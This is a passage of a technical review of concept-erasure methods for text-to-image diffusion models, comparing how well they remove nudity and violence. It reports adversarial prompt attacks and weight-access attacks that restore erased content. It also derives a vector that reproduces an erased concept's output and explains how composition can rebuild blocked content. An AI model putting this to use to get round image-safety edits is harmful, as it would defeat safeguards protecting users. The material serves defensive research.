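Hostile prompts, which people design to bring erased content back, are a harder test. Nguyen and colleagues used two sets of them. On the first, the unedited model's images gave 1,941 detections. CAD and ConceptPrune, which delete weights, left 62 and 98 of these. ESD left 279. UCE and RECE (a related closed-form method), which redirect words in cross-attention, left 971 and 481. One would expect deleting weights to work better if those weights help to draw nudity and don't just respond to its name. But on the second set, out of 414 detections, RECE left 4, CAD 5, UCE 64, ConceptPrune 83 and ESD 95. CAD did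 well on both sets, but deleting weights was not always better than redirecting words.

### Selecting whole modules

Li and colleagues' method, CeFlune, works with larger components called linear modules, each of which multiplies its input by one weight matrix. The idea comes from brain imaging, where researchers compare a person's brain activity during a task with activity at rest. CeFlune compares the model's activity on a prompt that names the concept with its activity on an empty prompt.

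For each module, CeFlune calculates a statistic that is larger when activity is spread evenly over many entries, and subtracts the input's value from the output's. Repeating this at every denoising step gives one curve for the concept and one for the empty prompt, both averaged over 60 random seeds. CeFlune selects the modules whose two curves show no significant rank correlation and fine-tunes only those, with a loss related to ESD's.

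For "church" and "parachute" on Stable Diffusion 1.4, this method selected six of the model's 264 modules. Li and colleagues measure success as the share of images in which a detector doesn't find the concept. For nudity, that share rose from 25 to 94 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 52.5 to 91 percent on Stable Diffusion 3. Training a selected subset of modules can therefore greatly reduce nudity on more than one architecture.

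The choice of modules explains only part of this. Li and colleagues repeated the training on randomly chosen modules. Averaged over six concepts, the unedited model scored 14 percent and CeFlune scored 97 percent. Training random modules scored 67 percent when the number of modules matched CeFlune's, and 74 percent when the number of weights matched. Much of the erasure therefore comes from the training objective, which can work through almost any part of the network. The choice of modules mattered more under attack. Changing the starting noise brought concepts back in 44 percent of cases after CeFlune, but in 85 to 89 percent with random modules.

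The selection also depended on the random seeds used. For "parachute", the modules selected from a single seed had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.20 to the final selection from 60 seeds. This measure divides the number of modules that two sets share by the number that appear in either. With 50 seeds, the similarity reached 0.83.

### Features for parts of the body

*PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for directions in the network's activations instead of weights or modules. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct activations by combining a few "features" from a fixed list. Jiang and colleagues train one on the output of a single cross-attention block in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The list has 1,280 features, and about 32 are active at any one image position.

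To find the features for nudity, they use 100 pairs of prompts such as "A photo of a naked woman, hyperrealistic 8k" and the same prompt without "naked". A feature's score on each set of prompts is its average strength multiplied by the fraction of denoising steps at which it is among the strongest. They keep features that score highly on the nudity prompts but not on those without "naked".

When Jiang and colleagues mapped these features onto the generated images, the features were active on particular areas of the body. The researchers then set groups of features to zero and counted NudeNet's detections:

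| Features set to zero | Armpits | Belly | Breasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 132 | 283 |
| Two armpit features | 21 | 90 | 194 |
| One belly feature | 102 | 37 | 250 |
| Three breast features | 38 | 52 | 7 |
| All six | 4 | 1 | 2 |

This is the most detailed evidence that nudity has identifiable components in the network. Each group of features has its largest effect on its own body part, and six features out of 1,280 account for nearly all the detections in these three categories. However, Jiang and colleagues found features for separate body parts, not a single feature for nudity. Armpits and bellies also appear in pictures of swimmers and athletes, so some of these features may be necessary for generating other images.

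The separation between body parts is also incomplete. Switching off the three breast features reduced detections of armpits by two thirds and of bellies by about 60 percent. These features may contribute to several body parts, or switching them off may lead the model to draw clothes, which would cover all of these parts. Detection counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

PEAK makes the erasure permanent by fine-tuning the U-Net's cross-attention layers so that the selected features stay inactive and the other features keep their usual activity. Detections on I2P fell from 582 to 6. The starting number is lower than in CAD's test, partly because studies use different confidence thresholds for NudeNet. When the features were chosen at random, the same training left 619 detections, slightly more than in the unedited model.

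Random choices did much worse in PEAK than in CeFlune, which makes sense because PEAK's selected features define what to remove. In CeFlune, the selected modules determine only where training may change the network, and the loss still refers to the concept by name. PEAK's result is therefore good evidence that the features represent nudity, but the edit is not localized in the sense used here, since it changes cross-attention layers throughout the U-Net.

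### Components that serve several concepts

A component that is necessary for nudity can also be necessary for other things. This is the main objection to treating these results as proof that nudity has components of its own, and much of the evidence for it comes from the same studies.

The deleted weights are a small share of the total, but there are still many of them. Li and colleagues count 0.99 million deleted weights, spread over all 16 feed-forward layers, when ConceptPrune erases "parachute". ConceptPrune takes its top $k$ percent from each row of a matrix, and CAD caps the number it deletes from each row, so both spread the deletions widely by design. Results from the two methods show that deleting a small share of the weights is enough to produce a large effect, but not that these weights lie together or are used only for nudity.

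ConceptPrune's second condition also protects other content less than it seems to. The size of the weight, $|W_{2,ij}|$, is the same in both scores, so it cancels when the method compares them. The condition therefore tests only whether hidden unit $j$ is more active on the target prompts than on the reference prompts, and any difference counts, however small. The method can still remove weights from a unit that is almost as active for "a cat" as for "a cat in Van Gogh style".

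Chavhan and colleagues report the kind of side effects this would produce. When they erased "English Springer", a breed of spaniel, a few related breeds disappeared as well. They also deleted "male" or "female" weights to change the gender of people in images of various professions. This worked 87 percent of the time on average, but in some of the failures the whole person vanished, evidently because the "male" weights were also involved in drawing a person.

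CAD selects weights for a concept without comparing it with other concepts. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted weights for one object class at a time, a classifier's accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78 to 71 percent on average, and from 77 to 64 percent when the target was "garbage truck". Erasing Rembrandt's style could also affect Caravaggio's similar style. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some components are responsible for many concepts.

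Li and colleagues measured the overlap directly by running CeFlune's selection for 40 concepts in seven categories on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and comparing the resulting sets of modules. Buildings shared many modules with one another, but some pairs from different categories also had a Jaccard similarity as high as 0.71. Part of this overlap may come from the method, which compares each concept with the empty prompt and could therefore repeatedly select modules that respond to almost any text. ConceptPrune and PEAK reduce this problem by comparing prompts that differ only in the target.

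If concepts share components, how an edit changes those components matters as much as which ones it changes. When Li and colleagues set the weights of CeFlune's modules to zero instead of fine-tuning them, the erasure rate fell from 97 to 87.5 percent, and the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 24.6 to 21.5. Setting a module's weights to zero removes everything it does, while fine-tuning can change its response to one concept and leave some of its other functions intact.

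When these studies erase nudity, they check for damage to other images only with everyday captions. Like the tests by Lee and colleagues, these checks could miss that a model can no longer generate swimmers or statues.

### Whether nudity is the harder concept

If nudity has components that researchers can find, it may not be harder to erase than a style. Li and colleagues compared many methods on the same concepts, using only prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 had produced the concept five times out of five. For some of these methods, the table gives the percentage of images in which a detector did not find the concept. SalUn fine-tunes the weights that matter most for the target concept, and SLD-max is the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion.

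| Method | SD 1.4: nudity | SD 1.4: Van Gogh | SD 1.4: church | SD 3: nudity | SD 3: Van Gogh | SD 3: church |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 52.5 | 32.5 | 33.5 |
| ESD | 68.5 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| UCE | 79.0 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 35.5 |
| SLD-max | 58.0 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 73.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| SalUn | 90.5 | 75.5 | 85.0 | 80.5 | 77.0 | 99.0 |
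| ConceptPrune | 85.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 86.5 | 100.0 |
| CeFlune | 94.0 | 99.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 99.0 | 92.5 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 11 of the 16 methods in the full comparison erased nudity less completely than Van Gogh's style, four erased it more completely, and one removed both entirely, along with most other content. Nudity therefore tends to be harder to erase than a named style, as the usual ranking has it, but not with every method. Two of the four exceptions, SalUn and ConceptPrune, select particular weights before editing, which fits the view that nudity can be traced to particular components.

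On Stable Diffusion 3, the tendency disappears. Seven of the 12 methods erased nudity better than Van Gogh, although three of the seven had little effect on either. Nudity's erasure scores also started higher, because the unedited model produced nudity in fewer than half of the images. ConceptPrune's high erasure scores on this model mean little, since its CLIP score on everyday captions fell from about 25 to about 15. The same applies to ESD's 100 percent for Van Gogh.

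"Church" doesn't fit the simple ranking either. It is an ordinary object, yet CeFlune erased it less completely than nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When Li and colleagues erased five concepts at once, the erasure rates for nudity and church fell to 65 and 67 percent, while the other three stayed at 89.5 percent or higher. One possible reason is that churches share towers, arches and walls with other buildings, which would fit the overlap they found among buildings. If so, whether a concept shares parts with others may matter more than whether it is explicit.

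Attacks with access to the model's weights give mixed evidence. When Chavhan and colleagues attacked ConceptPrune this way, they recovered nudity in 64.8 percent of cases and Van Gogh's style in only 2 percent, or 24 percent if the style classifier's top three predictions count. For four objects, their rates ranged from 0 to 34 percent. But when Nguyen and colleagues attacked ConceptPrune on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they recovered nudity in 76 to 78 percent of cases, church in 76 to 84 percent, parachute in 92 percent and tench, a fish, in 34 to 39 percent. Nudity was much easier to recover than tench, but no easier than church or parachute. Nguyen and colleagues did not report attacks on styles.

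Against CAD, such attacks restored nudity 68 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 percent for church and 18 to 22 percent for tench. Nguyen and colleagues read their attack results as support for the hypothesis that a small number of components store each concept. The nudity figures are at least partly evidence against it. If deleting the selected weights had removed the model's ability to draw nudity, a different prompt should not have restored it in about two-thirds of cases.

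### The evidence on violence

There is very little evidence that violence sits in particular components. The main experiments by Chavhan's, Nguyen's and Li's groups cover nudity but not violence. Zarei and colleagues include violent prompts, but only in a category that also contains nudity.

The most specific result comes from Jiang and colleagues, who found features in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that respond to blood and injured areas of the body. The features respond to the same areas at denoising steps 5, 10 and 20. When they suppressed these features during generation, the blood largely disappeared while the people and the scene stayed much the same. They show this in a handful of example images, without counts. They did not report training the erasure into the weights or testing it against attacks, both of which they did for nudity.

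Blood is also one of the easier parts of violence to locate, because it has a characteristic color and texture. One prompt in the collection by Zarei and colleagues describes a person being beaten with a stick, a scene that can be drawn without blood. A model should still be able to draw people, sticks and raised arms. Suppressing the features that Jiang and colleagues found might therefore remove the blood from a picture of a wound but leave a picture of a beating unchanged.

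## Prompts that never name nudity or violence

A caption rarely mentions everything in its picture. Botticelli's "The Birth of Venus" shows a naked goddess, but its title doesn't mention nudity. A generator trained on many pictures with captions like this can learn to draw nudity when a prompt gives only a title, period, genre or pose. It can learn to draw violence in the same way, since a caption may name a battle without mentioning blood or the dead.

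The training loss explains why. The network learns to predict the noise in whatever pictures came with a caption, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the possible answers:

$$\epsilon_{\text{best}}(z_t,c,t)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,\epsilon\mid z_t,c,t\,].$$

The mean is taken over the training pictures that fit both the caption $c$ and the noisy latent $z_t$. If many pictures captioned with a certain phrase show naked people, the phrase shifts the prediction toward nudity, even without the word "naked". An edit that changes only the response to "naked" can therefore leave the phrase's effect unchanged.

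Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, show two prompts in which the words "rhodesian" and "birth" led to images with exposed body parts. They describe both words as unrelated to nudity, which is true of the dictionary meanings, but the training data may connect them more closely. "Birth" can appear in captions for photographs of childbirth and for Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*.

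### How many unsafe prompts are explicit

I2P is the usual test for such prompts. According to Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models*, Schramowski and colleagues built it by searching Lexica for 26 keywords and phrases related to unsafe content, taking the first 250 prompts for each and removing duplicates. This left 4,703 of a possible 6,500 prompts, averaging 20 tokens each. Some are explicit and many produce harmless images, because nobody wrote them to test implicit wording.

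Chen and colleagues generated one image from each I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and labeled the images by hand. They also used an automatic tool to score each prompt for offensive language from 0 to 1. They counted a prompt as explicit if it scored at least 0.5 and produced an unsafe image, and as implicit if it scored lower but still produced one. Of the prompts, 0.72 percent were explicit, 43.16 percent were implicit, and the other 56 percent produced no unsafe image.

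The share of implicit prompts probably overstates how many prompts never name nudity or violence. The score measures how offensive a text sounds, and a prompt such as "nude figure, oil on canvas" names nudity without sounding offensive. It could therefore count as implicit even though an edit to the word "nude" might well work on it.

Offensive wording is also a poor predictor of unsafe images. The team also collected 500 sentences from 4chan, an anonymous message board, all of which score above 0.8. Only a quarter of the images made from them were unsafe. Many of the sentences express opinions and don't describe anything a model could draw. A filter that blocks offensive words would therefore stop many harmless requests and miss most of the unsafe ones in I2P.

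Chen and colleagues tested whether erasure works less well on implicit prompts, using 14 baselines on four collections, including I2P and the 4chan sentences. Nine of the 14 removed a smaller share of the unsafe images from implicit prompts than from explicit ones. ESD-u removed 47 percent for explicit prompts and 37 percent for implicit ones, and SalUn removed 83 and 70 percent. But the average over all 14 fell only from 60 to 57 percent, and UCE had a similar drop, from 57 to 54 percent.

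Another weakness of the comparison is that the explicit and implicit cases differ in more than explicitness. Based on the shares the team reports, about four-fifths of the explicit cases came from 4chan, where sentences average eight tokens, and none of the implicit cases did. The comparison is therefore between short abusive posts and longer descriptions of pictures.

The clearest exception was MACE, which removed 57 percent for explicit prompts and 66 percent for implicit ones. In training, it uses unsafe images and masks to locate the target within a picture. Chen and colleagues suggest that this makes it depend less on a prompt's wording.

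### How far an edit to one word reaches

The closed-form edit described earlier erases concepts incompletely because it changes a vector's output in proportion to the vector's overlap with the target. Suppose that the target vector $c$ for "nudity", the anchor vector $a$ and any other vector $x$ have length one, and that there is no penalty on large changes. The edit then shifts the target's output by $W_0(a-c)$, which turns it into the anchor's output. It shifts the output of $x$ by that amount multiplied by $c^{T}x$, the cosine similarity between $x$ and "nudity". The similarities in this table are invented for illustration.

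| Vector | Similarity to "nudity" | Share of the full shift | Share if the edit protects the neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nudity" itself | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| An explicit paraphrase | 0.9 | 90% | 94% |
| A harmless neighbor, such as "swimwear" | 0.7 | 70% | 0% |
| An implicit prompt | 0.2 | 20% | −2% |

The third column shows both problems, since the edit leaves the implicit prompt with most of its old effect and removes most of the harmless neighbor's. Making the edit stronger doesn't help, because giving the implicit prompt the full shift would take an edit five times as strong, which would move the neighbor by 350 percent of the full shift.

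Protecting the neighbor has a cost too. Call its vector $n$ and require that $Wn=W_0n$. The smallest edit that satisfies this and still sends $c$ to the anchor's output is

$$W-W_0=\frac{W_0(a-c)\,u^{T}}{u^{T}c},\qquad u=c-(c^{T}n)\,n .$$

The vector $u$ is the part of "nudity" that has nothing in common with the neighbor, and only this part now triggers the edit. Suppose the neighbor's similarity is 0.6 to the explicit paraphrase and 0.3 to the implicit prompt. The paraphrase then gets $(0.9-0.7\times0.6)/0.51$, or 94 percent of the full shift. The implicit prompt gets $(0.2-0.7\times0.3)/0.51$, slightly below zero. In this example, the implicit prompt shares nothing with "nudity" that it doesn't also share with swimwear, so protecting swimwear from the edit also protects the implicit prompt.

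A real prompt has a vector for each token, and the text encoder mixes context into each one, so "naked" has a different vector in "naked figure" than at the end of a long description of a street scene. The edit acts on each token's vector separately. The U-Net's output is far from proportional to its input, so 20 percent of the shift does not mean 20 percent less nudity.

### Looking for vectors that still work

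Even for the target, the edit redirects a vector and leaves the old output within reach. As long as $c^Ta$ is not zero, the vector

$$v=c-\frac{a-c}{c^{T}a}$$

gives exactly the output that "nudity" gave before. If the target and its anchor have a similarity of 0.5, for instance, then $v=3c-2a$. Its dot product with $c$ is 2, so the edit adds $2W_0(a-c)$ to $W_0(3c-2a)$, and the sum is $W_0c$. There may be no wording that produces this vector exactly, but an attacker only has to find one that comes close.

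RECE, a method from 2024, tries to close such gaps. According to *Empty SPACE*, it extends UCE with several rounds of generating prompts that can bring the erased concept back and editing the model against them. *Empty SPACE* compares RECE with UCE and with its own method, SPACE, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the percentage of images with nudity. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are two sources of prompts that researchers have optimized to get around safeguards.

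| Model | I2P nudity prompts | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 66.9 | 98.2 | 71.6 |
| UCE | 39.4 | 65.3 | 61.9 |
| RECE | 17.6 | 17.9 | 20.9 |
| SPACE, medium sparsity | 21.1 | 27.7 | 14.1 |
| SPACE, strong sparsity | 2.8 | 24.5 | 6.3 |

RECE does far better than UCE in every column, which suggests that searching for the remaining vectors is worthwhile. It also leaves about the same amount of nudity on all three kinds of prompt. SPACE with strong sparsity leaves the least nudity on I2P, but nearly nine times as much on the Ring-A-Bell prompts. A method's success on one set of phrasings therefore doesn't reliably predict its success on another. RECE may not be as consistent on other prompts, since its results differed widely between the two sets of hostile prompts that Nguyen and colleagues used.

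*Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different gap, in which the usual edit does not move even the target all the way to its anchor because large changes are penalized. The edit moves the target by $\|c\|^2/(\|c\|^2+\lambda)$ of the full shift, which is only half if the vector has length one and $\lambda=1$. The remainder is smaller for longer vectors, but Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that it grows when a complex prompt produces vectors unlike those used for the edit.

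Their method, ErasePro, replaces the penalty with a strict condition. Among all matrices that send each target exactly to its anchor's output, it picks the one closest to the original. It then works through the network in order:

1. It edits an early layer of the text encoder so that the target's output matches the anchor's.
2. It runs the target through the edited layer and passes the result on to the next layer.
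3. It repeats the edit there and continues up to the U-Net's cross-attention.

The two representations are already closer when they reach the later layers, so those layers need smaller changes. This matters because the U-Net's layers tolerate changes less well than the text encoder's. A disturbance of the same relative size degraded images only mildly when the team added it to the text encoder's first block, but ruined them when added to a U-Net cross-attention block.

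ErasePro's tests cover explicit and implicit nudity separately. In the explicit test, every prompt contained the word "naked", and the edit used "clothed" as the anchor. CLIP detected nakedness in all images from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, in 99 percent after UCE, in 64 percent after Concept Ablation and in none after ErasePro. The implicit test used all of I2P, with "nudity" as the target, the empty prompt as the anchor and a modified version of the algorithm. NudeNet's detections fell from 1,234 to 224 with the milder version of ErasePro and to 180 with the stronger one, leaving 18 and 15 percent of them.

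ErasePro's erasure was complete on explicit prompts and incomplete on I2P, as the cosine example would suggest. The exact condition applies only to the vectors on the list, and a prompt with a similarity of 0.2 gets about a fifth of the shift. But the two tests differ in anchor, algorithm and detector as well as in prompts. Naming the concept also does not always make erasure easier, since UCE failed almost entirely on "naked" but reduced the I2P detections by 70 percent, to 372.

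The stronger version of ErasePro also reduced image quality somewhat. Its FID on everyday captions was 29.6, compared with 26.1 for the unedited model, 27.3 for the milder version and 27.9 for UCE.

### Adding pictures to the words

When Li, Xu and colleagues gave ESD more and more words for nudity, erasure soon stopped improving while FID got worse. Their method, Co-Erasing, therefore uses pictures as well as words to describe the target.

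The unedited model first generates 200 images from the prompt "a photo of nudity". During training, an image encoder converts one of these images at a time into a few vectors, which the U-Net receives through a second cross-attention operation alongside the one for text. The U-Net adds the outputs of the two operations. The loss is the same as ESD's, with the word and the image together representing the concept. The image branch is removed after training, so the finished model has its original structure.

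A picture of a naked person also contains a face, a room and perhaps a bed, and training against all of these would damage the model. Co-Erasing reduces this risk by comparing the image's features with the word for the target and keeping those that match. For "church", the method concentrates on the cross and the Gothic windows and mostly ignores the trees. Li and colleagues tested each part of the method on nudity. The first two columns of results give the percentage of prompts that still produced nudity.

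| Description of nudity in training | Prompts written by people | Optimized prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only (ESD) | 20.4 | 76.1 | 17.3 |
| Word and unfiltered images | 4.3 | 32.6 | 23.0 |
| Filtered images only | 4.2 | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Word and filtered images | 0.9 | 17.0 | 18.8 |

This is good evidence that images capture forms of nudity that the word "nudity" misses. The loss function is the same in every row, and adding images removes about four-fifths of the nudity that ESD leaves on prompts written by people. Filtering prevents most of the loss in image quality. Images from the model itself also worked much better than real pornographic and suggestive photographs. With the photographs, 14.4 percent of ordinary prompts and 33.9 percent of optimized ones still produced nudity. The photographs presumably differ from the nudity the model generates.

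The paper's argument from CLIP representations is weaker. Images that still showed nudity after erasure were closer to generated pictures of nudity than to the word "nudity". But CLIP tends to place pictures nearer to other pictures than to any text, so the comparison would probably favor images even if they added no information.

When the team added pictures to MACE and erased 100 named celebrities, a combined score for erasure and preservation barely changed, going from 0.900 to 0.899. MACE had already reduced recognition of those celebrities to 4.5 percent, so there was little room for improvement. Still, the result fits the view that people usually ask for a particular face by name.

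A model trained against pictures of one thing may also stop drawing harmless things with a similar shape, pose or setting. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call this problem visual entanglement in *Beyond Text Prompts*. Their example is erasing "gun" while keeping "camera". Their method, TICoE, processes the reference pictures at several scales to help the model tell such things apart.

TICoE also replaces the single word with a range of descriptions. A language model writes $N$ variations on the target, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for "church", and each training step uses a random mixture of their vectors $e_i$:

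$$e_c=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i e_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1 .$$

The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the mixture stays among the descriptions instead of becoming a meaningless vector. Training then covers the space between the phrases as well as the phrases themselves, which should help against paraphrases. It is less clear that this would help with implicit prompts, because the variations on "church" all contain the word "church", and a similar list for "nudity" might contain nothing close to a prompt that produces nudity by mentioning a painter's period or a pose.

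### What counts as nudity

It is relatively simple to test whether a face or a style has been erased, because researchers can compare the output with a reference. A recognizer can match a face against photographs of the person, and a classifier or a panel can compare a picture with the artist's work. Nudity has no such reference, so the result depends on which body parts researchers count as nudity and what confidence threshold they choose.

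*Empty SPACE* counts an image as nude if NudeNet detects exposure with a confidence of at least 0.6. Its test on SD-XL counts bare feet, armpits and bellies as exposure. On I2P, the unedited SD-XL produced 61 such images, and SPACE reduced this to 16. These figures are not directly comparable with ErasePro's starting count of 1,234 on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, because ErasePro counts exposed body parts rather than images, and one image can contain several.

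Which body parts are counted can change which method scores best. ErasePro's count also includes feet, armpits and bellies, which make up more than half of the detections in the unedited model. The last column of this table shows the published figures with those detections subtracted.

| Method | All body parts | Without feet, armpits and bellies |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1,234 | 573 |
| UCE | 372 | 143 |
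| ESD-u | 317 | 143 |
| Concept Ablation | 291 | 66 |
| ErasePro, milder | 224 | 100 |
| ErasePro, stronger | 180 | 72 |

Both versions of ErasePro beat Concept Ablation when all the body parts are counted, but Concept Ablation has the lowest count when feet, armpits and bellies are left out. Even the shorter list includes men's bare chests, which many people would not call nudity. A developer who wants to block pornography and one who wants a model for young children could reasonably choose different methods based on the same images.

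NudeNet's results also differ from human judgments. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors with the majority view of three annotators on 8,015 images. The paper is a second version of the benchmark study that sorted I2P into explicit and implicit prompts. NudeNet matched the majority view on nudity in 81.8 percent of the images. Only 16 percent contained nudity, so a detector that never reported any would have been right in 84 percent. At least some of NudeNet's errors must therefore be false alarms, perhaps caused by bare but harmless parts of the body.

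### What counts as violence

Violence is harder to define, because the same object or action can be violent in one picture and harmless in another. A sword may be on display in a museum or being used to stab someone, and two people hitting each other may be boxers. Chen and colleagues define unsafe content by whether it might offend, threaten or cause anxiety, which depends heavily on the viewer's judgment. They found that blood could count as violence or horror, depending on the scene. The word "suicide" on its own tended to produce pictures that were sad but not violent.

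They reduced violence to five keywords: violence, fight, corpse, weapons and blood. They reduced horror to terms such as "distorted face" and "exposed bone". A model that answers questions about images then judged whether each picture showed any of the listed things. This was the best of the detectors they tried. It found 95 percent of the images that people had labeled as horror, while CLIP found 48 percent and a classifier trained on unsafe images found 16 percent.

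The resulting comparison of 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is one of the few to cover violence as well as nudity. The table shows the percentage of unsafe I2P images that seven of these methods removed for each theme when that theme was the target. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against hostile prompts.

| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 64.0 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
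| ESD-x | 42.2 | 39.8 | 16.6 |
| UCE | 64.6 | 65.4 | 5.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 46.8 | 79.0 | 27.2 |
| SalUn | 80.9 | 76.1 | 35.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 72.1 | 94.2 | 44.7 |
| SLD-max | 97.0 | 99.4 | 90.0 |

Eight of the 13 methods removed a larger share of violence than of nudity, although the difference was tiny for UCE. Horror was the hardest theme to remove for most methods. Chen and colleagues attribute this to horror's reliance on mood, atmosphere and symbols, whereas nudity and violence usually involve things a picture can show directly, such as body parts and blood.

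The test may overstate how well the methods erased violence. The same five keywords defined the target for the text-based methods and what the detector looked for, so both could miss a violent picture outside the list. Successfully erasing violence could also make images match ordinary captions less well. After AdvUnlearn erased violence, the CLIP score on everyday captions was 20.6, compared with 24.1 after it erased nudity.

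Chen and colleagues used Ring-A-Bell to produce 150 optimized prompts for nudity and 248 for violence. Nine of the 13 methods again removed a larger share of the violence than of the nudity. The difference was greatest for methods that steer the model during generation. SLD's milder setting removed 52 percent of the violent images but only 3 percent of those with nudity, while its strongest setting removed over 90 percent of both.

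Violence differs from nudity in how well a single word covers the theme. Chen and colleagues tested this with a negative prompt, which steers generation away from a chosen word without changing the model's weights. Steering away from "nudity" removed between 60 and 100 percent of the unsafe images from prompts about nudity, sex, seductiveness and genitalia. For violence, the results depended much more on the word. Each result seems to be based on only about 15 to 20 images.

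| Prompts about | Steering away from "violence" | Away from "weapons" | Away from "blood" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 100 | 13 | 33 |
| Fights | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Corpses | 89 | 63 | 74 |
| Weapons | 70 | 100 | 10 |
| Blood | 39 | 17 | 56 |

Steering away from "violence", the broadest of these words, removed only 39 percent of the unsafe images from prompts about blood. The narrower words missed large parts of the theme. For example, steering away from either weapons or blood removed none of the unsafe images from prompts about fights. The team concluded that the word "nudity" was enough to cover its whole theme, while violence needed at least two words, "violence" and "blood".

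## How a model can rebuild erased content from concepts it keeps

Suppose that an edit took away the effect of every word for violence, including "blood" and "weapons". The model could still draw people, kitchen knives and red liquid, because its developer wants it to. If it can put these things together in one picture, it can still draw violence. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, point out that a model that has lost "Superman" might still draw him from a man, blue tights and a red cape. The reasoning has three steps:

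1. The unwanted content is composable, so the model can make it out of constituents that it also uses in other pictures.
2. The edit keeps those constituents.
3. The model can combine them, even if it has never seen them together.

If all of this holds, the model can still produce the erased content unless the developer weakens one of the concepts that make it up, trains the model not to combine those concepts in that particular way, or blocks certain prompts or finished images.

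### Adding concepts together

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, worked out how a finished diffusion model can combine concepts without further training. They assume that the concepts $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are independent of one another once the image $x$ is fixed. The probability of an image given all of them is then

$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)\ \propto\ p(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(c_i\mid x)\ \propto\ p(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x\mid c_i)}{p(x)} .$$

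The factor $p(x)$ is the image's probability without a prompt, and each fraction measures how much more probable one concept makes it. Up to a scaling factor, a diffusion model's noise prediction is the gradient of the logarithm of such a probability, which researchers call the score. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the prediction for the whole combination is

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_i,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big].$$

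With a single concept, this is the ordinary guidance formula, and $w_i$ is the guidance scale. With several concepts, the sampler makes one prediction without a prompt and one for each concept, then adds up the differences between each concept's prediction and the unprompted one. For a sailboat under a pink sky, one difference moves the picture toward a sailboat and the other toward a pink sky.

Liu and colleagues tested this on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes with simple solid shapes. Each training picture showed up to five objects, but its label gave the position of only one. In a second dataset, each label described one spatial relation, such as "a red cube to the left of a blue cylinder". The table shows the percentage of generated pictures that satisfied every condition. The "if independent" rows show the score for one condition, squared or cubed.

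| Conditions combined | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | 86.4 | 59.2 | 31.4 |
| Object positions, if independent | – | 74.7 | 64.5 |
| Spatial relations | 60.4 | 21.8 | 2.8 |
| Spatial relations, if independent | – | 36.5 | 22.0 |

The model combined conditions that had never appeared together in its labels, and it placed three objects correctly more than four times as often as the best competing method. But as conditions were added, accuracy fell faster than it would have if each condition failed independently, so the conditions must interfere with one another. Relations were much harder to combine than positions.

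Liu and colleagues also applied the method to GLIDE, a text-to-image model that OpenAI had trained to avoid generating people. Combinations that included a person failed because the model had no usable concept of a person to add.

### The term that a single edit leaves out

Without the independence assumption, the product for two concepts $a$ and $b$ has one more factor:

$$p(x\mid a,b)\ \propto\ p(x)\,\frac{p(x\mid a)}{p(x)}\,\frac{p(x\mid b)}{p(x)}\,r(x),\qquad r(x)=\frac{p(a,b\mid x)}{p(a\mid x)\,p(b\mid x)} .$$

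This factor becomes an extra term in the noise prediction. Write $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ for the prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon(a)$ and $\epsilon(b)$ for the predictions with one concept, and $\epsilon(a,b)$ for the prediction with both. Then

$$\epsilon(a,b)=\epsilon(\varnothing)+[\epsilon(a)-\epsilon(\varnothing)]+[\epsilon(b)-\epsilon(\varnothing)]+I(a,b).$$

The interaction term $I(a,b)$ is what the combination of $a$ and $b$ adds beyond what each contributes alone. For example, if a prompt mentions a man and a horse, the model may draw the man on the horse, although neither word implies that.

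Now suppose that a developer wants to forbid only the combination. The edited model should make its old predictions for no prompt, for $a$ and for $b$. For both together, it should predict what it would for some harmless scene $h$. The first three terms on the right are then fixed, and the interaction term has to absorb the entire change:

$$I_{\text{new}}(a,b)-I_{\text{old}}(a,b)=\epsilon(h)-\epsilon(a,b).$$

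The developer wants a model that can draw either of two concepts alone but never both together, a rule known in logic as "exclusive or". Adding up a separate contribution from each concept can't produce this rule, because the sum can't change unless at least one contribution does.

When ESD erases a single concept, it trains the model's response to a word such as "violence". Its loss contains no prompt that lists a person, a knife and red liquid, so any change the edit makes to the model's response to such a prompt is a side effect.

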